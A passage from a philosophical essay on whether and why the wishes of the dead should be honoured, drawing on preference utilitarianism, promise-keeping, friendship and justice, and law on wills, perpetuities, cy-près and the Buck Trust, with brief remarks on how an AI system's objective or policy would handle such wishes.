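How long a preference lasts can easily matter more than a discount on past preferences. Suppose the father wanted the house kept for 20 years and the children have wanted to sell it for two. Multiplying strength by years gives 8 × 20 = 160 for keeping and 7 × 2 = 14 for selling, so keeping wins even if the father's preference gets half weight. But the children's preferences will continue, and if they last another 21 years whether or not the house is sold, their total is 7 × 23 = 161, and selling wins even if the father's preference gets full weight.

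The principle is harder to apply when people change their minds. Simbad wanted a burial at sea for most of his life, but in his last week, while fully competent, he decided he would rather lie in the churchyard with his family. The essay gives several reasons why his last wish might still win, including that it may have been better informed, or that he may have wanted a fitting end all along and only changed his view of what that was. If we assume that no such reason applies, the principle favours burial at sea. I suspect few people would accept this for their own funerals, but the essay accepts it as plausible advice for someone whose *only* goal is to maximise desire satisfaction.

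### Hare and Rabinowicz on prudence

Hare's own theory gives a preference utilitarian another possible reason to leave the father out. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he held that prudence requires people to give priority to maximising the satisfaction of their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, a requirement which omits now-for-then preferences. A wish about the time after one's death is always now-for-then, since its holder will have no preferences then, so Hare's prudent person gives such wishes no independent weight. In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker takes a broader view, describing a most prudent life as one in which a person always acted so as to best coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires.

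Hare's view of prudence affects his view of morality because he treats conflicts between people like conflicts within one person. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, illustrates the method with a teacher whose preference for cycling to a meeting has strength 4, while two waiting students prefer that he drive, with strengths 3 and 2. The teacher imagines being in each student's position with that student's preferences. Hare thinks that anyone who fully does this acquires an equally strong preference about what should happen in the imagined situation. The teacher then weighs all three preferences as if they were his own, and since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, he should drive.

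This method does not tell the children whether to imagine being in their father's position now or when he was alive. If they imagine it now, they find no preferences, but if they imagine it when he was alive, they find one of strength 8. Rabinowicz also thinks that the argument has a gap even when everyone is alive. The preferences that the teacher acquires are about different imagined situations, so they do not conflict with his own preference about the actual one, and it is not obvious why he should balance them.

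Rabinowicz discussed Hare's account in "Hare on prudence" (1989), and Hare replied in the same issue of *Theoria* with "Prudence and Past Preferences". Rønnow-Rasmussen associates Hare's reply with AX1, and warns that anyone who takes that route must also give up external preferences. In another 1989 paper, Rabinowicz suggested that the utilitarian attitude might be a generalisation of concern for oneself. If people are concerned mainly about their own futures, then a utilitarian who identifies with others will be concerned mainly about those people's futures, and the dead have no future. Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that a fact about human psychology could settle what we ought to do. Rabinowicz admitted that it is tricky to say why we should not identify with a person in the past.

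### Bykvist on whole lives

Krister Bykvist argued in 2003 that preference utilitarians can avoid the problem of past preferences without excluding any preference just because it is past. In *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’* (2007), he conceded some of the difficulties McKerlie had raised for his theory.

Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, separates how well off someone is at a particular time from how well their life goes as a whole. How well off they are at a time depends only on their attitude, at that time, towards their life at that time. Attitudes towards other times can still make the whole life better or worse. In one case, a writer finishes her major work and immediately falls into a coma in which she has no attitudes. During the coma, a publisher brings out her book, as she had wanted. Bykvist thinks that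 this adds to the value of her life, although it doesn't make her better off during the coma or before it. The added value lies in how the parts of her life fit together, and it either has no date or is scattered across both times.

He avoids dating the benefit to the time of the desire because that can make a period of life neutral for someone who disliked it. Suppose a woman dislikes her life when young, with strength 2, and has a hope of strength 2 for her later life, which comes true. If the satisfied hope counts towards her well-being when she is young, the total for those years is −2 + 2 = 0. Pitcher's way of dating harms and benefits has the same problem.

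On Bykvist's account, Tom would make his sister better off *now* by selling the house, but her old preference could still affect how well her life goes overall. The father has no present well-being, but a utilitarian who adds up the value of whole lives may have to include his wish. Extending the account to him needs some care, because the writer still exists while her publisher is at work, and because the account is about people's attitudes to periods of their own lives.

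Bykvist leaves open how much weight attitudes towards other times should have. He suggests that it may depend on how long the person had them, where they came from, how psychologically connected the person was at the two times, and whether what they wanted was objectively valuable. Some of these factors might give a utilitarian the kind of principled reason to discount past preferences that Rønnow-Rasmussen could not find. But they would not reduce the weight of every past preference, and a father's lifelong, well-considered wish might keep most of its weight.

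### When death removes a preference

Excluding the dead creates a problem that doesn't arise in the house example, where the father is already dead at the start. Peter Singer, who was a preference utilitarian when he wrote the first three editions of *Practical Ethics*, argued that killing is wrong because it goes against the victim's preference to go on living. But if someone kills a man on Monday who wanted to be alive on Friday, then by Friday his preference is the past preference of a dead person, and a utilitarian who gives such preferences no value cannot use Singer's explanation.

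She could try to recover it by counting the preferences of everyone alive at the time of the choice. The man's wish to live then counts on Monday, when the killer has to decide. But this rule makes her plans inconsistent over time. While the father is alive, the best plan for the house after his death is to keep it, by 8 to 7. The day after he dies, the best plan is to sell it, by 7 to 0, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything unexpected. The father therefore can't rely on any assurance about what will happen to his house.

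If she instead counts only the preferences of people who are alive when the results arrive, a death can improve the total by removing a frustrated preference from it. This would make the total a dangerous objective for an AI system to maximise. The degree of danger depends on how the objective scores frustration, and the problem is especially clear on Singer's view of preferences.

### Preferences as debits

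*Are animals* (McMahan, 2025) traces Singer's view to a challenge from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, the preferences of a newly created person can't outweigh it too. Preference utilitarianism would then permit killing a person to replace them with another whose desires were at least as strong and as likely to be satisfied.

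Singer replied that creating a preference and then satisfying it achieves nothing in itself. Having plenty of water is no reason to make ourselves thirsty. He compared an unsatisfied preference to a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the preference only cancels the debit, so a new person's satisfied preferences cannot make up for the frustrated preferences of someone who has been killed.

This reply works only if the victim's debit still counts after death. To see what happens if it doesn't, suppose the father is still alive and wants to go on living, with strength 20. The table gives the total for four outcomes under three ways of scoring preferences, leaving out everyone else's preferences about whether he lives.

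| Scoring | Father alive, house kept | Father alive, house sold | Father dead and excluded, house sold | Father dead but counted, house sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied preferences add their strength, frustrated ones add nothing | 28 | 27 | 7 | 7 |
| Satisfied preferences add their strength, frustrated ones subtract it | 21 | 19 | 7 | −21 |
| Satisfied preferences add nothing, frustrated ones subtract their strength (debits) | −7 | −8 | 0 | −28 |

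If preferences are debits and the preferences of the dead do not count, the best outcome is that the father dies. This holds however much he wants to live, because satisfying that wish adds nothing and frustrating it leaves no debit once he is dead. If the preferences of the dead do count, the worst outcome is that he dies and the sale goes ahead.

If satisfied preferences add to the total and frustrated ones subtract from it, the father's strong wish to live protects him even if the dead are excluded. It would not protect someone whose life was going badly enough. If the father had other frustrated preferences with a total strength of 15, the best outcome with him alive would score 21 − 15 = 6, less than the 7 for his death. Counting only satisfied preferences removes this reason to prefer his death, since a frustrated preference and a missing one both score zero. But it brings back Hart's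 challenge, because a replacement with satisfied preferences of strength 30 would more than make up for the father's death.

McMahan thinks there are decisive objections to the debit view. If satisfying a desire only returns a person to a neutral state, then satisfying desires never does anyone any positive good. A desire that stays frustrated would be a permanent privation, so on a purely preference-based theory no life could be worth living. McMahan adds in passing that perhaps the privation ends when the person ceases to have the desire. If it does, death ends the privation as effectively as satisfying the desire would, which is why the third row of the table is alarming.

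McMahan allows that the debit view fits some desires, such as most desires for water, which matter only if the person is going to stay alive. It does not fit what Bernard Williams called categorical desires, which give people a reason to go on living so that they can satisfy them. McMahan argues that if satisfying preferences contributes to well-being at all, acquiring and satisfying categorical desires must contribute too. Zed's wish for cremation belongs to neither group, because it gave him no reason to stay alive and, if it matters at all, it matters after he is dead.

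Singer recognised that the debit view seems to make it wrong to have children, since every child will have some frustrated desires. To avoid this, he added a second kind of value that does not depend on preferences and is found in things like pleasure, love and knowledge. McMahan replies that this creates a dilemma. If enough of this value can outweigh frustrated preferences, the happiness of enough new people can outweigh one person's desire to live, and people are replaceable after all. If no amount of it can, having children is still wrong. McMahan agrees with Singer that persons are not replaceable, but defends this on other grounds.

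Some views are less extreme than Singer's. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes "preference-affecting" views, which favour satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating satisfied ones for their own sake. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, distinguishes favouring something from merely disfavouring its absence. Most people dislike headaches but are neutral about not having one, so creating and then satisfying a desire not to have a headache does them no good, whereas getting something they positively favour does. This distinction would let a utilitarian keep Singer's point about thirst without treating every preference as a debit. But neither proposal determines whether a frustrated preference still counts after its holder dies.

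Avoiding the problem doesn't require giving the dead full weight, either. On the debit scoring, if the father's frustrated preferences keep a weight of $w$ after his death, the outcome in which he dies and the children sell scores $-28w$, compared with $-7$ if he lives and they keep the house. His death is worse if $w$ is more than a quarter. Half weight would therefore protect him, but a steeper discount might not, and the threshold would vary from family to family. A designer could instead forbid the system to kill anyone, whatever the total. The system would still have less reason to save people whose preferences are hard to satisfy, for instance when deciding which patients to treat first.

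## Are there reasons to honour the wishes of the dead if the dead cannot be harmed?

A utilitarian who gives the father's wish no weight of its own may still have reason to keep the house. The children may have promised him they would keep it, or neighbours writing their own wills may be watching what happens. Neither reason assumes that selling the house harms the father. The promise is a direct reason because it is about the father himself, while the neighbours' concern is an indirect one because it is only about what living people gain or lose.

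### Promises and rights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a promise seems to create an obligation immediately, by an act of will. If it does, the children's obligation began while their father was alive to receive their promise. The obligation also doesn't seem to depend on harm. Suppose a man promises to water his neighbour's plants and forgets, but rain keeps them healthy. He still seems to have let the neighbour down.

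According to Franchitti, some critics explain away a sense of obligation to the dead by calling the obligation mistaken, and others by calling it misdirected. A misdirected obligation is real, but we owe it to someone else, such as the relative who would inherit. The essay in Philosophy Now sides with the sceptics, on the ground that a duty requires someone we can harm or benefit. The sceptics can also point out that the neighbour could have lost his plants, whereas on their view the father could not have lost anything.

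Henry Sidgwick noted in the *Methods of Ethics* that a promise to someone who has died is an exceptional case, because the person who receives a promise can normally cancel it. *The Wishes of the Dead*, a teaching case from the National High School Ethics Bowl, gives an example. Zaina made several promises to Yvonne, who has since died and can no longer release her from them. One promise concerned a trust for research on caffeine and chronic disease, and its money is now going to waste. Zaina also wants to marry a new partner, which would break another promise.

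It is more sensible to ask whether Yvonne would have released Zaina than to say, harshly, that Zaina can never be free because Yvonne can never release her. Yvonne might well have released her in the case of the trust, if she wanted the money to do some good. It is harder to presume a release from the promise about marriage, since Yvonne may have had exactly this situation in mind when she asked for it.

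A promise binds only the person who made it. If Zed's sister listened when he said he wanted cremation but didn't agree to arrange it, she has no promise to keep. Rights could cover more cases, because people can make wills without their heirs' agreement. But on the interest theory of rights, a right protects an interest of the person who holds it, which is why Bowen, in *The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins*, treats posthumous rights as a marginal case. Someone who denies that the dead have interests would have to say that the right protects an interest people have while alive, such as being able to plan for their families.

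Even if such rights exist, they can't extend to everything a person might want to control. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, imagines a country where citizens can write a "perpetual vote" into their wills, which the government counts in every later election. He thinks we have overwhelming moral reasons to reject such a society, because political institutions no longer benefit or harm the dead, and the dead cannot learn anything relevant to the vote.

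### Friendship with the dead

Lam disputes the claim that the wishes of the dead amount to rights that almost always settle what to do. Dorsey (2022) points out in *Friendship and the Wishes of the Dead* that Lam can accept that we sometimes have good or even decisive reasons to follow those wishes. Dorsey finds those reasons in the friendship between the living and the dead, not in the welfare of the dead.

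He uses the example of a grandfather who wants his ashes scattered in Baffin Bay. Dorsey thinks that his grandson would be doing something wrong by not scattering them there, unless he had stronger reasons against it. (He leaves open whether this would be a specifically *moral* wrong.)

Dorsey argues from what living friends do for each other. If a friend wants to deliver a present to her mother, Dorsey thinks he has reason to help, although the wish isn't about her own welfare. She might also want to play a game that would bring her no pleasure, knowledge or achievement, and that she wouldn't want to play if she knew more about it. Dorsey argues that playing it would do nothing for her welfare. If friends have reason to go along with wishes like these, those reasons don't come from welfare, so they don't disappear just because the dead have no welfare to promote.

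This seems to match how people think about their own dead, but its implications for strangers are less clear. Dorsey extends the account through civic friendship, the relationship people have through shared political institutions. He thinks it exists even under a benevolent dictator, because rulers and subjects still influence each other, but can break down in extreme cases. This may explain why a court should care about the will of a citizen whom the judge never met. But civic friendship gives a doctor little reason to care what a dead tourist wanted, and perhaps gives nobody much reason to care what someone wanted who lived under a state that disappeared a thousand years ago.

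### Repairing a past injustice

Stemplowska, in *Duties to the Dead*, offers a reason that applies to strangers too. She thinks that posthumous harm is possible but develops an argument that does not assume it. Suppose a thief steals a novelist's manuscript from her publisher. Returning it would remove a barrier to her becoming a published novelist, and it would still do so if she had died in the meantime. The general argument goes roughly like this:

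1. Justice requires some concern for people's opportunities to have their preferences fulfilled, even when this does not improve their well-being.
2. Many people have strong preferences about what happens after they die.
3. An injustice can take away opportunities to have those preferences fulfilled.
4. Restoring such an opportunity after the victim's death therefore makes the injustice less severe.

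She defends the first step by arguing that it is disrespectful to ignore what people care about, and that many people care about impersonal matters at least as much as their own welfare. A policy that stopped everyone from pursuing their deepest impersonal preferences would need a special justification, even if it harmed nobody.

Stemplowska does not think that every preference counts. For example, people should not advance a racist's projects in the name of justice. Justice also does not necessarily require people to fulfil innocent wishes that would restrict their autonomy too much. She would like her daughters to speak to her every week when they are adults, but her wish does not give them a duty to do so.

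How much we can do for the victims depends on what counts as mitigation. On what Stemplowska calls the permissive view, fulfilling any suitable preference of the victim's counts. If a murdered woman wanted people to notice and remember her, a scholarship in her name mitigates the injustice. On the narrow view, mitigation has to address the particular loss. If a killer prevented an activist from giving money to a forest fund, someone else can give the money, provided she cared about the forest and not only about being the donor.

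One might object that we should not act for people without their consent. If vandals spoil a fence that someone is painting, a stranger should ask before repairing it, since the painter may want to do it herself. Stemplowska replies that we ask living people because they can change their minds. Since the dead cannot, their goals remain theirs, although changing circumstances make it harder to tell what those goals imply.

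The last step is the most doubtful. If nothing we do can benefit the murdered woman, it is unclear how a scholarship could improve her position, as the permissive view requires. The narrow view avoids some of this difficulty, because the forest does now get money that the murder would have denied it. But a sceptic can grant this and still deny that it makes the injustice *to the activist* any smaller. The argument will probably persuade people who already think that justice is about more than welfare, and few others.

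Stemplowska expects the living to have priority in most cases, since we can usually do far more for them, but she does not think they have it automatically. If a living person and a dead person have both had their reputations unjustly ruined, and the living person will never experience any effect of our efforts, she sees no reason to help the living person first.

Luper (2018), in *The moral standing of the dead*, also concludes that we can have duties to the dead. He argues that the dead have moral standing because events after their deaths can still advance or hinder their interests, so someone who denies posthumous harm cannot use his argument.

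### What the living gain

Ernest Partridge thinks that we can wrong the dead without harming them. He thinks this is also true of a living person whom someone libels in a remote place, with no effect on his life. To explain why such acts are wrong, he looks at the practice of keeping faith with the dead.

Partridge's main example is Alfred Nobel, who could have believed that nothing after his death would harm him and still have wanted his fortune to advance science, literature and peace. If his family had overturned his will and given the money to hospitals and orphanages, his life would have been no different. But if heirs did this routinely, people could not rely on their own wills, and few would bother to make such plans. People would lose the satisfaction of providing for what they care about, and later generations would lose things like the Nobel Prize.

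This is a good argument for having the practice, but it doesn't really show that the family would wrong *Nobel*. Partridge admits that his account looks rather self-regarding, and that a daughter who asks what her father would have thought isn't reasoning about her own will. He replies that she is deciding what to do within a practice, while he is explaining why a society should have it. Even so, the people who lose when heirs break wills are the living and their successors, so a critic could still call the daughter's sense of obligation misdirected.

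In *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis* (2019), Dees raises two objections to explanations like Partridge's. The first is that if the dead really have no interests, we should teach people to stop projecting themselves into the future instead of supporting their illusions. The Nobel example seems to answer this, because a person can want a prize to exist after their death without falsely believing they will be there to benefit from it.

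His other objection is that people don't have settled expectations about every case. In one example, Tyrone dies at 27, having shown no enthusiasm for having children, and his mother orders doctors to retrieve his sperm so that she can have a grandchild. Almost nobody thinks about this possibility in advance, so ignoring Tyrone's attitude doesn't upset any existing expectation. This is a gap in the indirect account, though it may shrink as such cases become better known.

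The Common Reader's *What Do We Owe Our Dead?* quotes the novelist Julian Barnes, who gave his brother two reasons for doing what their mother would have wanted. The first was that they had to do something, and every option involved a choice. This reason is modest, but it covers cases where nobody alive has a preference. If burial and cremation are otherwise equally good, the dead person's wish can break the tie. The second was that we hope people will do what *we* wanted when we die.

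The hope that others will honour our wishes after we die is the basis of a kind of reciprocity between generations. It is an unusual kind because we honour the wishes of earlier generations but depend on later ones to honour ours. Suppose each generation gives up 4 units of benefit to honour its predecessors' wishes and gains 10 from having its own honoured. A generation that does both gains 6 overall. But a generation that ignores its predecessors saves 4, and it loses the 10 only if its successors respond by ignoring its wishes. Purely self-interested people should therefore keep the practice going only if the chance of that response is more than 40 per cent.

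De Baets (2023) argues in *Posthumous Dignity of Dead Persons* that the living, the dead and the unborn form one moral community because each generation passes its heritage on to the next. That may be a reason for gratitude, but gratitude doesn't obviously require doing what the dead wanted, especially when the heritage includes their prejudices.

People debated much of this in response to the forum post *What we owe the past*. The post imagines a conservationist whose grandchildren spend the trust fund she left for rainforests on exterminating all but a few very cute species. It argues that we owe something to people like her, and that even selfish people should care because they will soon be in the past themselves.

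One commenter agreed that a norm of respecting past people could help protect our own preferences, but doubted that much follows from this. It may not be good for future people to respect everything that present people want, and there may be better ways to influence them, such as writing persuasive arguments. Another suggested treating past people's views as evidence about what is right, without giving their wishes any moral weight. The philosopher who found it implausible to count past preferences in the utilitarian sum thought the only reasons left were instrumental, and perhaps some based on moral uncertainty, though he was sceptical of these. He thought societies probably function more smoothly when people can expect others to make some effort to carry out their wishes.

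If he is right, we have no reason to honour a wish when ignoring it would leave everyone's expectations as they were.

### The secret deathbed promise

J. J. C. Smart (1956) describes a man dying on a desert island who asks his only companion to see that his fortune goes to a jockey club. The companion promises to do so, but after being rescued realises that a hospital could do much more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise.

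The philosopher Alida Liberman explains that straightforward act consequentialists, who judge each act by its own consequences, base the obligation to keep promises on the expectations that promises raise. Once the man has died, he cannot feel disappointed, and nobody else has expectations about the promise. Suppose giving the money to the hospital would do 90 units more good than giving it to the club, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the truth would come out and a thousand people would each lose reassurance worth 1 unit. The expected loss is 10 units, so an act utilitarian who gives the dead man's wish no weight should help the hospital.

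She should also have made the promise, since it comforted a dying man and had no drawback. *A plethora of promises — or none at all* raises a related problem for utilitarians who explain promises by the assurance they give: it becomes obligatory to make promises that seem optional. On this account, almost everyone at a deathbed should make sincere-sounding promises and then do whatever does the most good.

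A rule utilitarian judges acts by whether they follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. One possible rule is to keep deathbed promises except when nobody would find out they were broken. But if people generally accepted this rule, the dying would know it, and a promise made in private would no longer reassure them. A rule without the exception seems better, so the companion should give the money to the jockey club.

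It is hard to explain why this should matter to the companion. Smart uses A. K. Stout's distinction between two ways of asking "What if everyone did that?" In the causal version, we ask whether our act will lead others to do the same. An act utilitarian already takes this into account, and on the island the answer is no. In the hypothetical version, we ask what would happen if everyone did it, even though our act will not cause this. Smart thinks it is irrational to follow a rule for this reason when we know that breaking it would do more good.

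An act utilitarian could reply that people are not very good at keeping such secrets, or at being trustworthy only when it affects the outcome. One forum commenter is happy to know that her partner would continue some of her projects if she died, and thinks he would struggle to convince her of this if it weren't true. This is a good reason to become a person who keeps promises, but it doesn't show that the companion does anything wrong if he breaks one without bad effects.

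### One policy for many promises

Smart's example concerns one person making one decision. Neither Smart nor the others in this debate apply it to an AI system, so the extension here is an inference from their arguments. Suppose 10,000 people have each made a secret deathbed promise, and all ask the same AI system whether to keep it. If the system follows a single policy, its developer is effectively choosing what happens in all 10,000 cases.

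The number of cases doesn't by itself favour keeping the promises, because the benefits of breaking them increase too. If each breach does 90 units more good, breaking all 10,000 promises does 900,000 units more. The difference is that people can find out how the system treats such promises without anyone exposing a broken one, because a tester can invent a deathbed promise and ask the system what to do about it. People also learn more from the answer than they would from the companion's breach, since it indicates how the system will treat their own last wishes.

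Suppose two million people expect someone to consult the system about their wishes, and each would lose reassurance worth 1 on learning that it recommends breaking secret promises. The expected loss is then 2,000,000 times the chance that they learn of the policy, so it exceeds 900,000 if that chance is above 45 per cent. In that case even an act utilitarian should choose a policy of keeping the promises. She doesn't need Stout's hypothetical question to reach this conclusion, because the policy actually affects what people expect.

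With different numbers, breaking the promises could still have the better outcome. The best policy might also include exceptions, since many people would be comfortable with a system that overrode their wishes about a jockey club to save lives. And the argument protects only the kinds of wishes that living people want honoured after their own deaths. It would give little reason to honour the wishes of someone who died centuries ago wanting regular sacrifices at his tomb, unless people today saw ignoring him as a sign of how the system would treat them.

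The argument also depends on people being able to discover the policy. If a developer could reliably hide it, the expected loss would shrink towards zero, and a developer who cared only about total utility would have a reason to do so.

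## How far does the law let the dead bind the living?

A legal system can't easily hide its policy on the wishes of the dead, as an AI developer might, because people need to know the rules before they write their wills. Courts and legislatures have also had centuries to see what happens when those wishes conflict with what living people want. Their experience is useful evidence about what works, but a rule can last a long time without being right. Lam mentions a donor who left money for a park that only white people could use. The city of Macon, Georgia, ran the park on those terms for decades.

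Smolensky (2009) observes in *Rights of the Dead* that American law upholds most bequests, burial requests and organ-donation choices, even when they conflict with the preferences of the living. Some of these rules may exist only to influence how living people behave. Smolensky thinks this explanation is incomplete because it ignores cultural norms and what seems to be an innate desire to honour the dead.

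### How a will takes effect

A will takes effect only when its author dies, and the author can revoke it at any time before then. In England and Wales, the Wills Act 1837 requires a will to be in writing, signed and witnessed by two people. After the death, a court confirms the authority of an executor, usually someone the author chose, who collects the property, pays the debts and taxes, and distributes the rest.

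If the executor keeps the money, the people who should have received it can sue. If it should have gone to charity, a public official such as the attorney general can usually sue on the public's behalf. A wish that no living person has standing to enforce may therefore go unfulfilled, however clearly it was written down. Wishes can also go unfulfilled because of delay. Dorsey notes that most jurisdictions limit the time for recognising or challenging a will, so people who would have benefited from a will found twenty years after the death have little legal recourse.

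Courts disagree about whether to enforce a dead person's instructions when everyone with a claim to the property wants to depart from them. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), an English court let a young man have stock at twenty-one that he was due to receive at twenty-five, because nobody else had an interest in it. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a Massachusetts court made a son wait until the ages his father had chosen, although he too was an adult and nobody else could receive the money.

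### Shares reserved for the family

Many legal systems prevent people from leaving all their property as they like. In France, a parent with one child can freely leave half the estate, a parent with two children a third, and a parent with three or more a quarter. If a French father of two leaves €300,000, his children can together claim €200,000, even if he wanted it all to go to a friend. German law gives disinherited children a claim to money worth half what they would have received without a will. English law sets no fixed share, but a spouse, a child or someone the dead person supported can ask a court for reasonable financial provision.

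Lam quotes Max Weber's claim that people have had complete or nearly complete freedom to choose their heirs only twice in history, in republican Rome and under English law. Lam also points out that John Locke, who believed in a natural right to leave property by will, argued at much greater length that children have a right to inherit. The two rights conflict because a parent who is free to leave everything to a friend can disinherit the children.

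The French father's wish has full effect on €100,000 and none on the other €200,000, which is the reserved share. The strength of his preference changes neither amount, whereas a preference-utilitarian sum would give a stronger preference more weight. Debts work the same way, because creditors are paid before anyone named in the will.

### The rule against perpetuities

English landowners once used a fee tail, or entail, to fix who would inherit an estate for generations. Each heir could live on the land but could not change the line of succession. According to Lam, newly rich buyers disliked entails because they kept estates off the market, but often wanted to create their own once they had bought land.

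Judges responded in the late seventeenth century with the rule against perpetuities. In its traditional form, the rule voids a future interest unless it is certain from the start that the interest will either vest (roughly, belong to someone for good) or fail within 21 years after the death of some person alive when the interest was created (a "life in being"). The rule doesn't directly limit how long a trust can last, but in practice it limits the dead's control over property to about a century.

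The will of Wellington Burt, a rich Michigan industrialist who died in 1919, used almost all the time the rule allows. Burt spitefully directed that his fortune should stay out of his descendants' hands until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime. That grandchild died in 1989, so the money became available in 2010, 91 years after Burt's death. The condition was valid because it counted only grandchildren who were alive when Burt died. If he had written 22 years, the gift would have been void under the traditional rule. It would also have been void if he had included grandchildren born after his death, since one of them might have outlived everyone alive in 1919 by more than 21 years.

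Several places have since weakened or abolished the rule. Delaware repealed it in 1995 for everything except real estate, Alaska followed in 1997, and Ireland abolished it in 2009. A 1964 Act only relaxed the rule in Britain, although Lam says that Britain repealed it that year. A 2009 Act replaced the calculation about lives with a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts in England and Wales.

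The American repeals made possible "dynasty trusts", which can hold a family's wealth for ever, out of reach of many taxes and creditors, on conditions the dead founder chose. Lam attributes the repeals mainly to states competing for the business of wealthy families, who wanted to avoid tax. The repeals are therefore weak evidence that people now think the dead deserve more control.

Charitable trusts can last indefinitely even where the rule against perpetuities survives. CALI's *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts* includes a Texas case in which the trial court found that a charitable trust was not subject to the rule. Judges have therefore needed another way to deal with charitable gifts that are no longer useful.

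### Redirecting a charitable gift

Courts can redirect some charitable gifts under a doctrine called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". In its traditional American form, the doctrine applies if the donor's purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal and the donor also had a more general intention to give to charity. For example, a St Louis fund for travellers on their way to settle the West needed a new purpose once there were no more settlers.

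The doctrine protects the donor's wider aim by giving up a narrower one, so the outcome depends largely on how broadly a court describes what the donor wanted. Georgia O'Keeffe gave 101 artworks to Fisk University, a historically black university in Nashville, on condition that it display them together and never sell them. When Fisk ran short of money, a trial court decided that she had cared specifically about those conditions. The Tennessee Court of Appeals decided that she had wanted to promote the study of art in Nashville and the South. The appeals court's reading eventually allowed Fisk to share the collection with an Arkansas museum in return for $30 million.

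People can also abuse the power to redirect a gift. In *Da Costa v. De Pas* (1754), a donor had left £1,200 for teaching Jewish law and religion, a purpose English law did not then accept as charitable. The king gave £1,000 of it to support a preacher and to instruct foundlings in Christianity. This use was very unlikely to be as near as possible to what the donor wanted.

Modern English law gives more grounds for changing a charitable gift than the traditional American test. Part 6 of the Charities Act 2011 allows a change when the original purposes have been fulfilled as far as possible, use only part of the money, refer to an area that is no longer suitable, or are no longer a suitable and effective way to use the property. Section 67 requires whoever writes the new scheme to consider the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to its purposes, and current social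 and economic circumstances.

English judges can still stay very close to what a donor wanted. In 1928 an anonymous donor gave about £500,000 to accumulate until it could help pay off the whole national debt. The fund eventually reached about £600 million, far less than one per cent of the debt, and had no realistic chance of achieving its purpose. The trustee wanted the money to go to other charitable causes, and the Attorney General wanted it used to reduce the debt. Lewison (2023), in *Zedra Fiduciary Services UK Ltd v Attorney General*, upheld a decision to put it towards the debt.

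### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a former nurse, lived in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. Her husband had left her his stock in the Belridge Oil Company, and they had no children. According to *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987), she signed five wills between 1961 and 1973, each of which set up a charitable foundation that could spend money only in Marin. The last left the residue of her estate to care for the needy there and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes "in that county". She died in May 1975.

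Buck's Belridge stock rarely traded, so nobody knew exactly what it was worth. The San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* puts the bequest at about $7.6 million, while the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Buck thought she was leaving $10 million. The tax authorities allowed a deduction of about $11.7 million. In 1979, Shell bought Belridge for $3,665 a share, which made the trust's 69,156 shares worth about $253.5 million.

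Buck had chosen the San Francisco Foundation, which served five counties, to distribute the money. The foundation knew about the higher value when it accepted the trust. By its own account, it then had to spend roughly $30 million a year in Marin, which had 7 per cent of the Bay Area's population and the fewest people below the poverty line. It gave three times as much in Marin as in all the other counties combined. One Marin grant paid for a swimming coach at a homeowners' association with a members-only pool.

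But Marin still had uses for the money. In a January 1983 memorandum quoted by Dale, the Foundation's director, Martin Paley, wrote that worthwhile requests exceeded the available income and that he expected this to continue for at least five years.

The Foundation could have changed the restriction without going to court under its "variance power", but only by a unanimous vote of its distribution committee. In January 1984, four members voted for change, two voted against and one abstained. The Foundation instead asked a court for permission to start spending an unspecified part of the income in its other four counties after three years. It argued that the trust's growth, Marin's wealth and the greater needs elsewhere made the restriction "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not claim that Marin's needs had all been met, or that spending the money there was impossible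 or illegal.

John Simon, a Yale law professor, supported the petition for a different reason, which he called "posthumous surprise". Foundations with more money generally serve wider areas. Buck's gift fitted this pattern when she wrote her will but departed far from it after the sale to Shell, so Simon asked whether she would have wanted to be the one exception. Her lawyer and neighbour, John Elliott Cook, said she would have wanted the Marin restriction whatever the amount.

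The trial began in February 1986 before Judge Homer Thompson, who excluded evidence about needs in other counties. The Foundation could still try to show that its spending in Marin was inefficient, but this meant criticising charities it had chosen and praised, and the charities were furious. In July, after nearly six months of trial, the Foundation withdrew its petition and resigned as trustee. Some objectors who wanted the money spent elsewhere refused to settle, so the judge still had to decide the legal question.

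Thompson ruled against them on 15 August. Nobody had shown that it was impossible, illegal or impracticable to spend the income in Marin, and he held that neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy was enough for cy-près. This was in line with earlier California cases. For example, *Estate of Puckett*, a 1980 appeal decision, cites an earlier interpretation that required the impossibility or impracticality to be permanent. He also found as a fact that Buck had intended the trust to serve Marin "irrespective of its value".

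The second finding matters more for the philosophical question. If it was correct, the Foundation wanted to override Buck's wish rather than work out what it implied in new circumstances. The finding is hard to check because Buck apparently never considered a fortune on that scale. Her five consistent wills show that she cared about Marin, but she wrote them all before the estate turned out to be so large.

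Dale argues that the Foundation's lawyers had expected to need an appeal, because existing law was against them. Nobody appealed, so the case did not change the doctrine, but it cost the trust more than $12 million in the parties' legal fees. Reformers later persuaded the drafters of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have since adopted, to let courts redirect gifts that have become "wasteful". Even this might not have helped the Foundation, since under the leading American restatement of trust law, a merely better use of the money is not enough.

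Buck's restriction was also less narrow than it looked. The will required trustees to spend the money in Marin, but the benefits could go to people anywhere. The court later chose three "major projects" in the county from 21 proposals, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund*. One was a centre for research on ageing. A new body, the Marin Community Foundation, took over the rest of the grants in 1987. Its *Our History* puts the trust's current value at over $1 billion, on top of more than $1 billion in grants already made in Marin.

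### The body

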